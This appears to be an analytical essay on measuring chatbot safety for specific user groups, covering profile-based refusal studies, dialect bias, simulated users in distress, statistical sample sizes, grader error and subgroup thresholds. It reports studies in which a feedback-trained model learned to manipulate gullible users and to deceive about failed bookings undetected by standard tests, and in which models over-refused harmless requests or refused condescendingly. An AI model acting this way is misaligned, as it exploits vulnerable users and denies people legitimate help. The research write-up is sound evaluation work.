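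When the question included five facts about the user, scores for answers to highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4. The gap between the judge's scores with and without the profile narrowed from a little over 2 points to between 1.3 and 1.4 in health, and from about 1.8 to between 0.7 and 0.9 in finance. Kempermann and colleagues conclude that disclosure is not enough. However, the judge was allowed to deduct a point, and that rule could account for the whole remaining gap in finance. The health gap is too large for the rule to fully explain. Real users may also reveal less than they say they would.

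A model may also fail to use the information it has about a user. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), Yeonjun In, Wonjoong Kim and colleagues gave 18 models requests, each with a user profile that made it risky. For example, a person with depression asks how much zolpidem would be dangerous, and a pregnant woman asks a shopping assistant to buy beer. A model passed only if it refused. The researchers then paired some of the same requests with profiles of people for whom they were harmless, such as a healthy adult with no criminal record. In these cases, a model had to help in order to pass.

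| Model | Refused when the profile made the request risky | Refused when it did not | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.4% | 8.2% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 20.0% | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.4% | 5.1% | 13.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 46.2% | 35.7% | 10.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.8% | 30.5% | 33.3 |
| Average of all 18 | 18.6% | 18.4% | 0.2 |

The last column shows how much a model's refusals depended on the person. On average, the models refused people at risk about as often as everyone else. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals depended most on the profile, but it still refused three in ten harmless requests. The test is harsh, because a model would fail it even if it answered the zolpidem question with a good warning and a crisis line. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

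Models' answers suit children much better when the child's age is stated. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, 2026) gave 13 models 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask, and used a model judge to score from 1 to 5 how well the answers suited a child. With no sign that a child was asking, the models averaged between 2.7 and 3.3. Wording that implied a child raised scores by about 0.9 points. Instructions that stated the age raised them by about 1.7 points, which put every model above 3.8 and the best at 4.98.

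A low score did not always mean danger. The most common fault in the answers with no cue was an explanation that didn't suit a child's stage of development, which appeared in 88% of them. But some failures were serious. Among 65 answers to questions in which a relative might be hurting the child, about a quarter suggested turning to a parent or family member without excluding the relative who might be responsible.

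These results suggest that many models can answer a child well but don't do so by default. A certifier who tests a chatbot with the child's age in its instructions will therefore see much better answers than children get when the developer doesn't know their age.

### Different answers to different people

A model can also treat users differently when it should treat them alike. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The correct answers did not depend on the biography. But on the questions about misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate for users with little education and for non-native English speakers, and accuracy dropped most for users who were both.

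Country mattered less by itself. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did about equally well for highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China, but Claude did worse for those from Iran. Claude also refused to answer less-educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused these users no more often than anyone else. The topics Claude refused to discuss with less-educated users from Iran or Russia included female health, drugs and nuclear power. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's refusals to less-educated users, and in fewer than 1% of its refusals to highly educated users.

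The biographies were partly caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, but a chatbot that stores earlier conversations may have collected the same facts about them.

Users can also reveal their background without stating it. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, compared how models judged the writers of texts in African American English and in standard American English. The models associated African American English with more negative traits, even though they said fairly positive things about African Americans when asked directly. This prejudice also affected the models' decisions about people.

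Some newer models still show dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model rate 2,019 pairs of tweets that differed in dialect but had the same meaning. The models generally rated the African American English version as less intelligent and more aggressive. The gap widened when the models saw both versions together, as they might when ranking job applicants, so a test that shows a model one applicant at a time can understate the bias.

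It is less clear how these judgments affect the safety of answers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, refused more requests when users said they were Black, but refused almost none when the request was in African American English. The dialect users got more direct answers, which were also more negative about politics and religion. The study used one fixed opening for each dialect, so its wording may partly explain the effect. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 downloadable models on writing tasks and found that the least fluent English prompts got noticeably worse answers, although the models did not copy the users' spelling mistakes.

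A certifier therefore can't predict which group will get worse answers. Extra refusals can almost disappear when the same fact about a user is presented differently. Most of these follow-up tests used small or downloadable models, so they don't establish how the largest commercial models now treat users with little education or poor English.

### People in mental distress

The newest commercial models have been tested more with simulated users in mental distress, and the best of them do well. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play users with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or a fear of abandonment, and to try to draw harmful replies from nine chatbots over up to ten exchanges. A model judge scored the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

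The chatbots gave the most concerning replies to simulated users with psychosis or mania, and the fewest to those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Replies were significantly less concerning when the simulated users were mentally healthy but wanted the same things from the chatbot, such as reassurance or agreement. Testing only with healthy users would therefore have made the chatbots look safer than they were for users with these conditions. Scores also worsened as the conversations went on, which a test with single questions would miss.

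Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an almost perfect score of 1.02, and the next best was GPT-5 with 3.02. Claude models also played the users and did the judging, which could have favoured Claude. When GPT-5 took over both roles, Claude's score rose to 1.9, but the researchers did not retest the other chatbots that way. Because the simulated users were trying to provoke failures, the scores don't measure how often failures happen in ordinary use.

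Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, isolated the effect of delusions. They simulated 30 people in growing distress, each in two versions, one with a delusion (such as the belief that the chatbot was a god) and one without. Both versions eventually mentioned self-harm, suicide or an intention to hurt someone.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41%, and three smaller models in 53–61%. The models recognised distress about equally often in both versions, but the weaker ones were much less likely to act on it when the user was deluded, and in the worst case referred them to help 4.5 times less often. A model could therefore pass a test of how it handles suicidal users and still fail those who believe that self-harm has a spiritual purpose.

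When Aquilina and colleagues had the models assess the user's distress before replying, safety improved for users without delusions but not for those with them. Having the models check for delusions and then plan a suitable reply narrowed the gap between the two groups but did not eliminate it.

These tests use simulated patients, but similar failures occur with real ones. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots misrepresented their sentience or abilities to every user in its sample, and often responded badly to suicidal or violent thoughts. The study looked at people whose conversations had already gone wrong, so it can't show how common these failures are.

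### A model that learned to exploit 2% of its users

In the cases so far, nobody trained the model to treat a group worse. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training can produce such treatment without anyone intending it. They started with Llama 3 8B, which its developer had already trained to be safe. They had simulated users give its answers a thumbs up or down, trained it to produce more of the answers that earned approval, and repeated the process several times.

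In one setting the model acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, theft or violence. When every user rewarded encouragement to act on these temptations, the model soon learned to give it. The researchers then had only 2% of users reward such encouragement. Short descriptions implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the other 98%, who rewarded good advice, were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and give everyone else sensible advice, because that earned the most approval overall.

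Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change, because the model's scores were no different from before the training.

A test of average behaviour misses harmful answers that are triggered by cues about the user's character, because ordinary test prompts don't contain those cues. Suppose gullible users send 2% of messages, and the model gives harmful answers to 80% of those messages and 0.1% of everyone else's. Its failure rate in actual use is about 1.7%, but the test measures 0.1%, so the model is certified under a limit of 0.5%. Testing ten thousand more prompts of the same kind would only make the 0.1% estimate more precise.

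To prevent the harm, Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a certifier would have been more confident in a model that was about as dangerous as before. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In one setting, where the model had learned to lie about failed travel bookings, it stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar risk, that training a model to be truthful can accidentally reward deception that is harder to detect.

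These results are evidence that such behaviour can happen, not that any released chatbot does it. The users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected manipulation to be rewarded. They also saw harmful behaviour emerge in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, but no other team appears to have published a replication of the 2% experiment. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models learned to convince real human raters that wrong answers were right. That study supports the general idea that models can learn to game human approval, but not the finding that they single out a minority of users.

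A certifier would have trouble finding such a model from the outside. Another model could often detect the harmful answers in the replies to the training prompts, at least when the harm was obvious, but only the developer has those prompts. Without them, a certifier would have to invent test users with many different traits and hope to include the one that matters.

### What it costs to tailor answers to the user

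Testing a chatbot with invented users doesn't invade anyone's privacy, but requiring it to recognise real users who are at risk and answer them differently does.

To adapt its safety behaviour to each user, an AI system needs a profile of that user. *PSG-Agent* (2025) proposes a safety filter that takes account of a user's profession, health and tolerance for risk, using their conversation history. The profiles that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compiled for their study covered income, religion, sexual orientation and mental state. A company that kept such records about every user could leak them, sell them or have to hand them to a government. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella acknowledge the danger and suggest profiles that stay on the user's own device, expire or remain under the user's control.

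People who reveal more about themselves may also get less help. Claude 3 Opus told one user with little education that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", but it answered other users. By the standard of Yeonjun In and colleagues, a shopping assistant should refuse to buy cocktail ingredients for an adult with depression, and a chatbot should not tell someone once convicted of arson how to light a fire. Such caution can be insulting even when it is well meant, and many adults with depression would say that what they drink is none of the assistant's business. If users learn that mentioning an illness leads to refusals, they will stop mentioning it, and the chatbot won't have the information it needs to protect them.

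A profile can also weaken a model's safeguards. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that a chatbot that remembers personal details about a user may mistake a harmful request for a legitimate one because it fits those details. The model in the 2% experiment exploited users it knew were gullible, though a careful chatbot could use the same knowledge to protect them.

A default answer that is safer for everyone provides some of the benefit without any profile. The weight-loss answer could have begun with its warning about eating disorders instead of ending with it. The FDA similarly restricted codeine for all young children because doctors couldn't easily tell which of them were in danger. A warning takes other users only a few seconds to read, but they may stop paying attention if every answer starts with one. A certifier could limit this by giving a model judge each answer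 along with descriptions of several invented users, and asking for a prominent warning only where the judge finds a serious danger to one of them.

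## Can small groups be measured well enough?

If a chatbot's safety varies with language and personal circumstances, a certifier may want a separate failure rate for each group. Checking that a small group's rate is below a low limit takes many test cases. Developers can easily produce more prompts, but they also need people to translate them and judge the answers. Mistakes in judging can make the chatbot's failure rates for two groups look very different even when it is equally safe for both.

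### How many cases a low limit takes

Suppose a tester runs n independent prompts from one group and finds no unsafe answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the group makes up 1% of a random sample, the tester has to run about 300,000 prompts to get 3,000 from that group.

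A model that is safe enough can easily fail this test. If its true rate of unsafe answers is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 prompts without one. If the test instead used 19,400 prompts and allowed up to 12 unsafe answers, the same model would pass 82% of the time, and a model exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time.

The formula used to calculate an upper bound on the error rate also matters. Zhou and Wang (2026) compare several in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*. Hoeffding's, a popular one, is valid but so cautious that a limit of 1 in 1,000 would take about 1.5 million error-free trials instead of 3,000. They also tested a common shortcut, loosening a system until its measured error rate just meets the limit. With 200 examples and a 5% limit, the true error rate exceeded the limit in 49–73% of their simulated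 trials.

### Comparing one group with another

It is harder to show that two groups differ than to measure an overall effect. Consider a drug trial with N patients, half of them on the drug, whose outcomes have a standard deviation of σ. The drug's effect is the difference between the average outcomes of the two halves. Each average has a variance of 2σ²/N, and the variances add:

effect in the whole trial: 2σ²/N + 2σ²/N = 4σ²/N

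Now divide the patients equally into men and women. Each sex has half as many patients, so the variance of its estimated effect doubles to 8σ²/N. The subgroup difference is one effect minus the other:

difference between the sexes: 8σ²/N + 8σ²/N = 16σ²/N

The estimated difference between two equal-sized subgroups has four times the variance of the estimated overall effect. Variance falls in proportion to the number of patients, so a trial that needs 1,000 patients to detect the overall effect would need four times as many, or 4,000, to detect an equally large subgroup difference. It would need sixteen times as many, or 16,000, if the difference were half that size. With 1,000 patients and an 80% chance of detecting the overall effect, the trial would have only a 29% chance of detecting the equally large difference and about an 11% chance of detecting the smaller one.

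AI tests have no control group, but the factor of four still applies. Detecting a gap between two halves of a test takes four times as many prompts as detecting a gap of the same size between the whole test and a fixed limit. The numbers become large when failures are rare. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% failure rate from a 1% rate, a tester needs about 2,300 prompts in each language, and distinguishing 0.2% from 0.1% takes about 23,500 in each.

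Every extra comparison also adds a chance of a false alarm. If a tester makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

This is how the ISIS-2 investigators could find star signs for which aspirin seemed useless. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of 20 comparisons gets a threshold of 0.25%. The tester then needs about 1.9 times as many cases to keep the same 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Similarly, to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 in all 20 languages, a tester needs about 6,000 trials without a failure in each language instead of 3,000.

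### Why more prompts may not mean more evidence

AI testers have a great advantage over drug researchers because they can choose how many cases to take from each group. They can write or translate 3,000 Zulu prompts without also running 297,000 in other languages. If they also want the average for all users, they can weight each group's result by its share of actual use.

Small groups are hard to measure well because too few people are available to do the work. If a native speaker takes three minutes to judge an answer, 3,000 answers take 150 hours, and doing the same in 20 languages takes 3,000 hours. The full set in the joint test by nine government bodies had only about 700 prompts per language, yet Vij and colleagues report that most languages had few reviewers and little cross-checking. Realistic users are even scarcer. A tester who wants 3,000 questions from people with diabetes needs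 to know what such people ask and how much they reveal, and a few invented profiles can't supply that variety.

Testers may be tempted to reach 3,000 by running 300 prompts ten times each, but a model that refuses a prompt once will usually refuse it again. Let ρ measure how alike the answers to the same prompt are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different prompts) to 1 (always the same verdict). With m answers to each of n prompts, the test is worth roughly this many independent trials:

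n × m / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 answers give about as much information as 3,000 / 5.5 ≈ 545 independent ones, so finding no failures puts the failure rate below about 0.55%, not 0.1%. Repeating the same prompts more times would never raise this effective number above 600. Repetition is still useful for finding prompts that fail only occasionally.

The same problem arises when many cases come from a few people. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a speech-recognition test set with 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. The number of Black women in the test set matters more than the number of recordings for measuring how well the software understands Black women.

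### Translation and the test sets that exist

A test that uses badly translated prompts may measure the translation instead of the model. In the joint exercise, translation software kept mixing Mandarin into the Cantonese prompts, so a native speaker had to correct them heavily. Even an accurately translated prompt can stop testing what the original tested. The Canadian reviewers judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law. One prompt meant to test copyright violations no longer did so, because it mentioned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which was out of copyright in Canada.

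A developer may cite a multilingual test set as evidence that its model is safe in all the set's languages, without checking the quality of each language slice (the part of the set in one language). *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, August 2026) audited 25 slices from 20 datasets and one retest of an existing dataset. Seven slices were in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French.

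Their best evidence comes from UbuntuGuard, a set of safety policies and conversations in ten African languages. Its developers used the same English source material and machine translation for Hausa and Swahili, and had one native speaker check 20 samples in each language. They set a minimum score of 70 for translation quality. The Swahili policies scored 93.30 and the Hausa policies 66.37, but the developers released the Hausa policies anyway. The Hausa conversations scored 93.31, so the software could translate ordinary Hausa well but struggled with formal policy text. Checking only 20 samples is also weak protection, because even if all 20 were good, up to 14% of the translations could be bad.

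Only six of the 25 slices came with a figure for how well the human labellers agreed in that language. The lowest was 0.13 for a Swahili slice, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was higher in Hausa, the language with the least text, where two slices had 0.75 and 0.66. Onuoha and colleagues think the Swahili labellers disagreed because the categories, which researchers had designed for comparing countries, did not match the distinctions local people make.

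Some datasets that look separate also share data. Four of the Swahili datasets draw on the same pool of tweets with different labels, and one of them merges three older collections into 101,014 items. Passing two of these tests therefore doesn't count as passing two independent tests. None of the audited datasets covers self-harm in Hausa, so a developer who relied on them would have no result for that group and topic.

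The number of prompts in a slice limits what even a perfect result could show. M-ALERT, a safety test translated into French, has about 15,000 prompts, so a model with no failures would have a failure rate below about 0.02% on prompts of that kind. The paper on *TukaBench* describes 986 Hausa prompts, enough to bound the rate at 0.3%, but the public release that Onuoha and colleagues checked had only 300, enough to bound it at 1%. Another Hausa slice has 14 prompts. A clean result there would still be consistent with a failure rate of 19%, which would be hard to defend as a limit even for prompts designed to provoke failures.

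The audit has weaknesses. One person rated each slice, and nobody checked whether a second person would give the same ratings. Onuoha and colleagues found the datasets by following citations and searching, so they probably missed some in Hausa and Swahili. But the translation scores and prompt counts don't depend on the ratings, and those figures are enough to show that a claim to cover a language can rest on very little evidence.

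### When the grader makes mistakes

Grading errors can distort a comparison even when the prompts are good and plentiful. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 1% of prompts in each of two languages, and a model judge catches 90% of them in both. In one language the judge also marks 5% of safe answers as unsafe, and in the other only 1%. The measured failure rates are

first language: 1% × 90% + 99% × 5% = 5.85%

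second language: 1% × 90% + 99% × 1% = 1.89%

The model is equally safe in both languages but looks three times as dangerous in the first. Running more prompts would not correct this. If the limit were 0.5%, even a perfect model would fail in both languages, because the judge's false alarms alone would exceed that limit.

If the certifier knows how often the judge catches failures (c) and how often it raises false alarms (f), it can correct the measured rate:

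true rate = (measured rate − f) / (c − f)

For the first language this gives (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 1%, as it should. But the certifier has to estimate f by having people check answers in that language. To know a 5% false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point, people would have to check about 7,300 safe answers, and the remaining error in f would still leave the corrected failure rate anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%.

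Reviewers can save work by checking only the answers the judge flags. In a test with 3,000 prompts in the first language, the judge would flag about 27 unsafe answers and 149 safe ones, which reviewers could sort in a day. They would not see the three unsafe answers the judge missed. They could check a random sample of the unflagged answers, but finding no unsafe answers among 300 would show only that fewer than 1% of the unflagged answers were unsafe. To show that a system meets a limit of 1 in 1,000, reviewers have to check thousands of answers or know that the judge almost never misses an unsafe answer in that language.

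Model judges make more mistakes in some languages than in others. When Vij and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with those of human reviewers in all ten languages, the two disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu, 10.6% of the Mandarin, 8.9% of the Farsi, 8.3% of the French and 6.7% of the Korean. They disagreed on at most 5% in the other four languages. The Japanese figure is larger than the gap in acceptable answers between English and the other languages, which was 10–15%. The exercise avoided this problem by giving the human verdict priority, but a developer that relied on the judge alone could mistake its errors for a difference in safety, or miss a real difference.

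The judge most often went wrong when an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful help. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The answer explained what the test would need and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human reviewers rejected it because it helped the user run the test. Such errors make a model look safer than it is. They could also hide a difference between languages if a model gives answers like this more often in one of them.

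Human reviewers are an imperfect standard too. In the joint exercise, some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. When an English answer and its counterpart in another language got different verdicts, the answers themselves differed in over 80% of cases, but in the rest the reviewers may have applied different standards. The problem may be worse in languages with fewer reviewers. Onuoha and colleagues report that the judge and the human reviewers in *TukaBench* agreed on only 69.4% of Hausa answers, so small gaps between Hausa and other languages in that test are weak evidence of a real difference.

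### Borrowing evidence from similar groups

Testers who cannot get enough cases from a group can combine the group's own result with evidence from other groups. Instead of choosing between the group's own rate and the pooled rate, they can take a weighted average of the two, which statisticians call partial pooling. A simple version is

estimate = pooled rate + w × (group's own rate − pooled rate)

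w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is how much the true rates typically vary between groups, and s is the typical chance error in this group's rate. Suppose the pooled rate is 2%, τ is one percentage point, and a group has three failures in 50 cases, or 6%. With so few cases, s is about two points, so w is about 0.2 and the estimate is 2.8%. If the group had 5,000 cases and the same 6% rate, s would be about 0.2 points, w would be 0.96, and the estimate would be 5.8%.

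Herlihy and colleagues developed a more flexible version for groups that combine several traits, and tested it on a system that predicts which diabetes patients will soon return to hospital. A sample of 5,000 patients included only 620 women over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 groups defined by race, age and sex had fewer than 25 patients.

Their method, structured regression, describes each group's rate as a sum of parts: a general level, an adjustment for each trait, and a further adjustment for the particular combination. The six Hispanic women over 80 can then draw on evidence from other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. The method chooses the adjustments θ to minimise

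Σ (estimated rate − group's own rate)² / s² + λ × Σ |θ|

The first sum penalizes departures from each group's own result, and the penalty is larger for groups with more reliable results. The second sum penalizes every adjustment. When λ is zero, each group gets its own rate, and when λ is very large, every group gets the same average. The researchers set λ by repeatedly hiding part of the data and choosing the value that best predicted the hidden part.

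They had drawn the samples from almost 74,000 hospital admissions, so they could check the estimates against the system's results for the full set. Structured regression was much more accurate than using each group's own rate, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Two older partial-pooling methods did about as well. Structured regression also narrowed the 95% confidence intervals by up to 20% while keeping them about as reliable. A tester would otherwise need about 56% more cases to narrow an interval by 20%, so at best the six women give as precise an estimate as nine or ten would without the method.

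The tests found no differences between groups on one measure, the share of high-risk patients the system missed. Herlihy and colleagues warn that this does not prove the system treated everyone equally, because the intervals were so wide that large differences could have gone undetected.

Partial pooling also suits a certifier less well than a researcher. It gives the best estimates on average across many groups by pulling unusual results from small groups towards the rest. If one small group is in much more danger than the others, its estimated risk will therefore be too low. The children who had never had dengue were such a group. A certifier can use partial pooling to decide where to test further, but it should not let a low pooled estimate override several failures in a small group.

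How useful data from one language is for another depends on the model. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes classifiers that detect harmful requests from a model's internal states. The researchers added examples from one low-resource language to the training data, then tested the classifier on that language and on others. A score of 1 meant that it caught every harmful request and raised no false alarms. For Google's Gemma, the average score was 0.912 in the same language and 0.908 in the others, so the examples were almost as useful there. For Meta's Llama, the score fell from 0.804 to 0.628. A certifier who had seen only the Gemma result would rely far too heavily on data from other languages when assessing Llama.

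### Guarantees that hold within each group

Another approach lets a system answer only when it is confident and passes other cases to a person. The developer runs the system on labelled examples, calculates an upper bound on its error rate at different confidence thresholds, and chooses the lowest threshold that keeps the bound below a set limit. If the examples come from all groups together, the guarantee covers only the average error rate across those groups.

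Such a guarantee can conceal large differences. Zhou and Wang applied a pooled threshold with a 20% limit to software that detects AI-generated images. Fakes made up no more than 2% of the images it accepted as real for the generators BigGAN and GLIDE, but 23–30% for Midjourney and VQDM. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) similarly finds that a pooled threshold is stricter than necessary in languages with plenty of data and too loose in difficult ones. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) warns that thresholds checked only in English give speakers of lower-resource languages less reliable decisions, with no sign that anything is wrong.

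The obvious fix is to set a separate threshold for each group, based on that group's own examples. In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, this keeps wrong automatic labels below the limit in every language without retraining the model, but people have to review a much larger share of cases in some languages than in others. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) finds that translating users' messages first also reduces the gaps, but the system then depends on the translation.

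Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured the drawbacks of setting separate thresholds for groups of multiple-choice questions and for smaller groups within them. They applied the Bonferroni correction so that all the guarantees would hold at once. If a small group had too little data for its own threshold, its questions used the larger group's threshold. When the mix of groups changed after the thresholds were set, a pooled threshold exceeded its 10% error limit in up to 47% of trials. On one set of science questions, the new method never exceeded the limit in 500 trials with two of the three models. Salem and colleagues point out that, by the 3/n rule, the true rate of violations could still be 0.6%. The share of questions the two models answered was also 22 to 37 percentage points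 lower than with a pooled threshold. On a harder set of questions, the method either made them decline everything or did not fully protect the worst-off group.

A guarantee within each group still requires enough examples from that group. Salem and colleagues required at least 30 examples before giving a group its own threshold, but 30 answers without a failure are barely enough to support a 10% limit on the failure rate. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would require about 3,000 such answers from the group.

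Developers may choose a setting on pooled examples and apply it to each group to avoid collecting as much data. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, show how this can go wrong. They had three language models debate multiple-choice questions and then either answer or defer to a person. They set the system's allowance for wrong answers at a multiple of the models' usual error rate, and chose that multiple using pooled questions from eight subjects. Overall, 93.9% of the answers the system gave were correct.

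They then set a separate error limit for each subject, using the same multiple of the models' usual error rate in that subject. In law, the system answered 74.3% of the questions and got only 73.0% of those right, so about one law question in five got a wrong answer that no person reviewed. The models were worst at law, so law had the loosest limit, which allowed 80% wrong answers. The limit for maths was 14%, and the system deferred every maths question. When the researchers broke down the pooled system's decisions by subject, accuracy ranged only from 91.5% to 96.8%. The failure therefore came from tying each subject's limit to its past errors. A certifier who set each language's limit relative to the model's usual failure rate in that language would make the same mistake, and would protect speakers of the worst-served languages least.

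Wang and colleagues suggest giving each group its own setting, but their system answers very few questions without a lot of labelled data. In one test, cutting the labelled examples from 5,319 to 1,329 reduced the share of questions it answered from 26.8% to 0.1%. A small group with its own setting would avoid wrong answers mainly because the system would rarely answer its questions.

Groups missing from the examples have no guarantee. In simulations, Zhou and Wang set thresholds on three groups and tested them on three others. With their most precise formula, the error rate exceeded a 10% limit in 27% of trials, although the guarantee allowed this in only 10%. Using the strictest threshold required by any of the first three groups cut this to 1% of trials, but the share of cases the system handled itself fell from 62% to 2%. Separate thresholds also can't help when the system has no information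 about a person's group, such as when someone with diabetes asks about fasting without mentioning their diabetes.

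## Which groups should count?

A certifier who requires evidence from separate groups needs a rule for when to stop, because the number of possible groups quickly outgrows any testing budget. Ten yes-or-no traits, such as having diabetes, being in debt or being under 18, divide users into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups. If the tester may also ignore some traits, for example to look at everyone with diabetes, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 groups, including the whole population. Dividing each of the original 1,024 groups by language, of which people speak more than 7,000, gives over seven million.

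If each group needs 3,000 answers, which take about 150 hours to judge, one full-time reviewer would need about 77 years to cover all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no traits in a single language. Some combinations would also have no members. If each trait applied to a tenth of people, independently of the others, a billion users would probably include nobody with all ten.

A certifier could choose groups based on legal protection, size, how severe the harm could be, or a known cause of failure. Alternatively, it could search the test results for groups for which the system performs badly.

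### Law, size and severity

Legally protected categories such as sex, race and age are the usual choice. Legislatures have already debated them, every developer in a country would test the same ones, and existing records often include them. But the law differs between countries, and people at risk from an AI system may not belong to any protected category.

*Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. Ninety percent compared demographic groups, mostly by sex, race or ethnicity. Only 19% grouped people by socioeconomic traits such as income, and 14% by clinical traits such as a particular disease. None grouped people by limited English proficiency or by disability, although disability is legally protected.

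The researchers then examined three AI tools at Stanford Health Care. One predicts which laboratory tests are unnecessary, another looks for a rare heart disease in electrical recordings of the heart, and the third predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. The researchers asked 28 patients, clinicians and developers which people the tools might harm, and identified eleven vulnerable groups. These included patients on dialysis, whose laboratory results fluctuate, patients taking blood thinners, people without stable housing and people with limited English. Only one group, young Black athletes, involved race. Their normal heart recordings can look like signs of disease.

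Most of these were worries rather than measured failures, and all came from one health system. But a developer reported that earlier versions of the readmission tool worked less well for patients with diabetes or mental illness. Mahamadou and colleagues also cite a test in which a breast-screening system performed fairly across race, ethnicity and age, and so would have passed an audit limited to protected categories, but did worse on certain kinds of image and tumour.

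Choosing the largest groups protects the most people per test, but it would have missed the stroke patients in the prasugrel trial, who were fewer than 4% of the total. Choosing by severity means starting with the groups that could suffer the worst harm. Suppose one flaw gives 1% of a million users a wrong opening time, and another gives 1% of 10,000 users a fatal drug dose. The first affects 10,000 people and the second kills 100, so most certifiers would test the smaller group first. Severity alone doesn't keep the list short, though, because a bad answer could kill people in thousands of different situations.

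### BiDil: approving a drug by race

Knowing why outcomes differ between groups can shorten the list of groups to test, because it shows which differences between people matter. When the cause is unknown, a regulator may have to use a broad category instead, as the FDA did with the heart failure drug BiDil.

BiDil combines two older drugs that widen blood vessels. *Medical Management and Device-Based Therapies in Chronic Heart Failure* describes a trial of the combination in 642 patients in the 1980s. In that trial, 38.7% of patients on the combination died, compared with 44.0% on a placebo, a difference that could have been due to chance. In a later trial, patients on another drug, enalapril, had a higher survival rate than those on the combination. The FDA rejected BiDil in 1997.

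Researchers then went back to the old data and found signs of a larger benefit in Black patients. Only 49 Black patients had taken the combination in the trial that suggested this (Steimle and Schües, 2025, *Is pharmacogenetics being racialized?*). The finding was weak by the standards Peto applies to subgroup results, but it led to a new trial with 1,050 patients who identified as Black. In that trial, where everyone also took standard treatment, 6.2% of patients on BiDil died, compared with 10.2% on a placebo. The investigators stopped the trial early because of the difference, and in 2005 the FDA approved BiDil for Black patients only.

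The new trial was good evidence that BiDil helped the patients in it, but not that race made the difference, because all of them were Black. In *Flaws in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration's Rationale*, Ellison, Kaufman and colleagues (2008) criticise the decision to run a trial in Black patients alone. They argue that the earlier subgroup analyses were too small, were done after the results were known, and compared racial groups that also differed in other ways.

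Critics also suspected a commercial motive. According to Scientific American's *Milestones in the Development of BiDil*, the original patent was due to expire in 2007, but a new patent on treating Black patients lasted until 2020.

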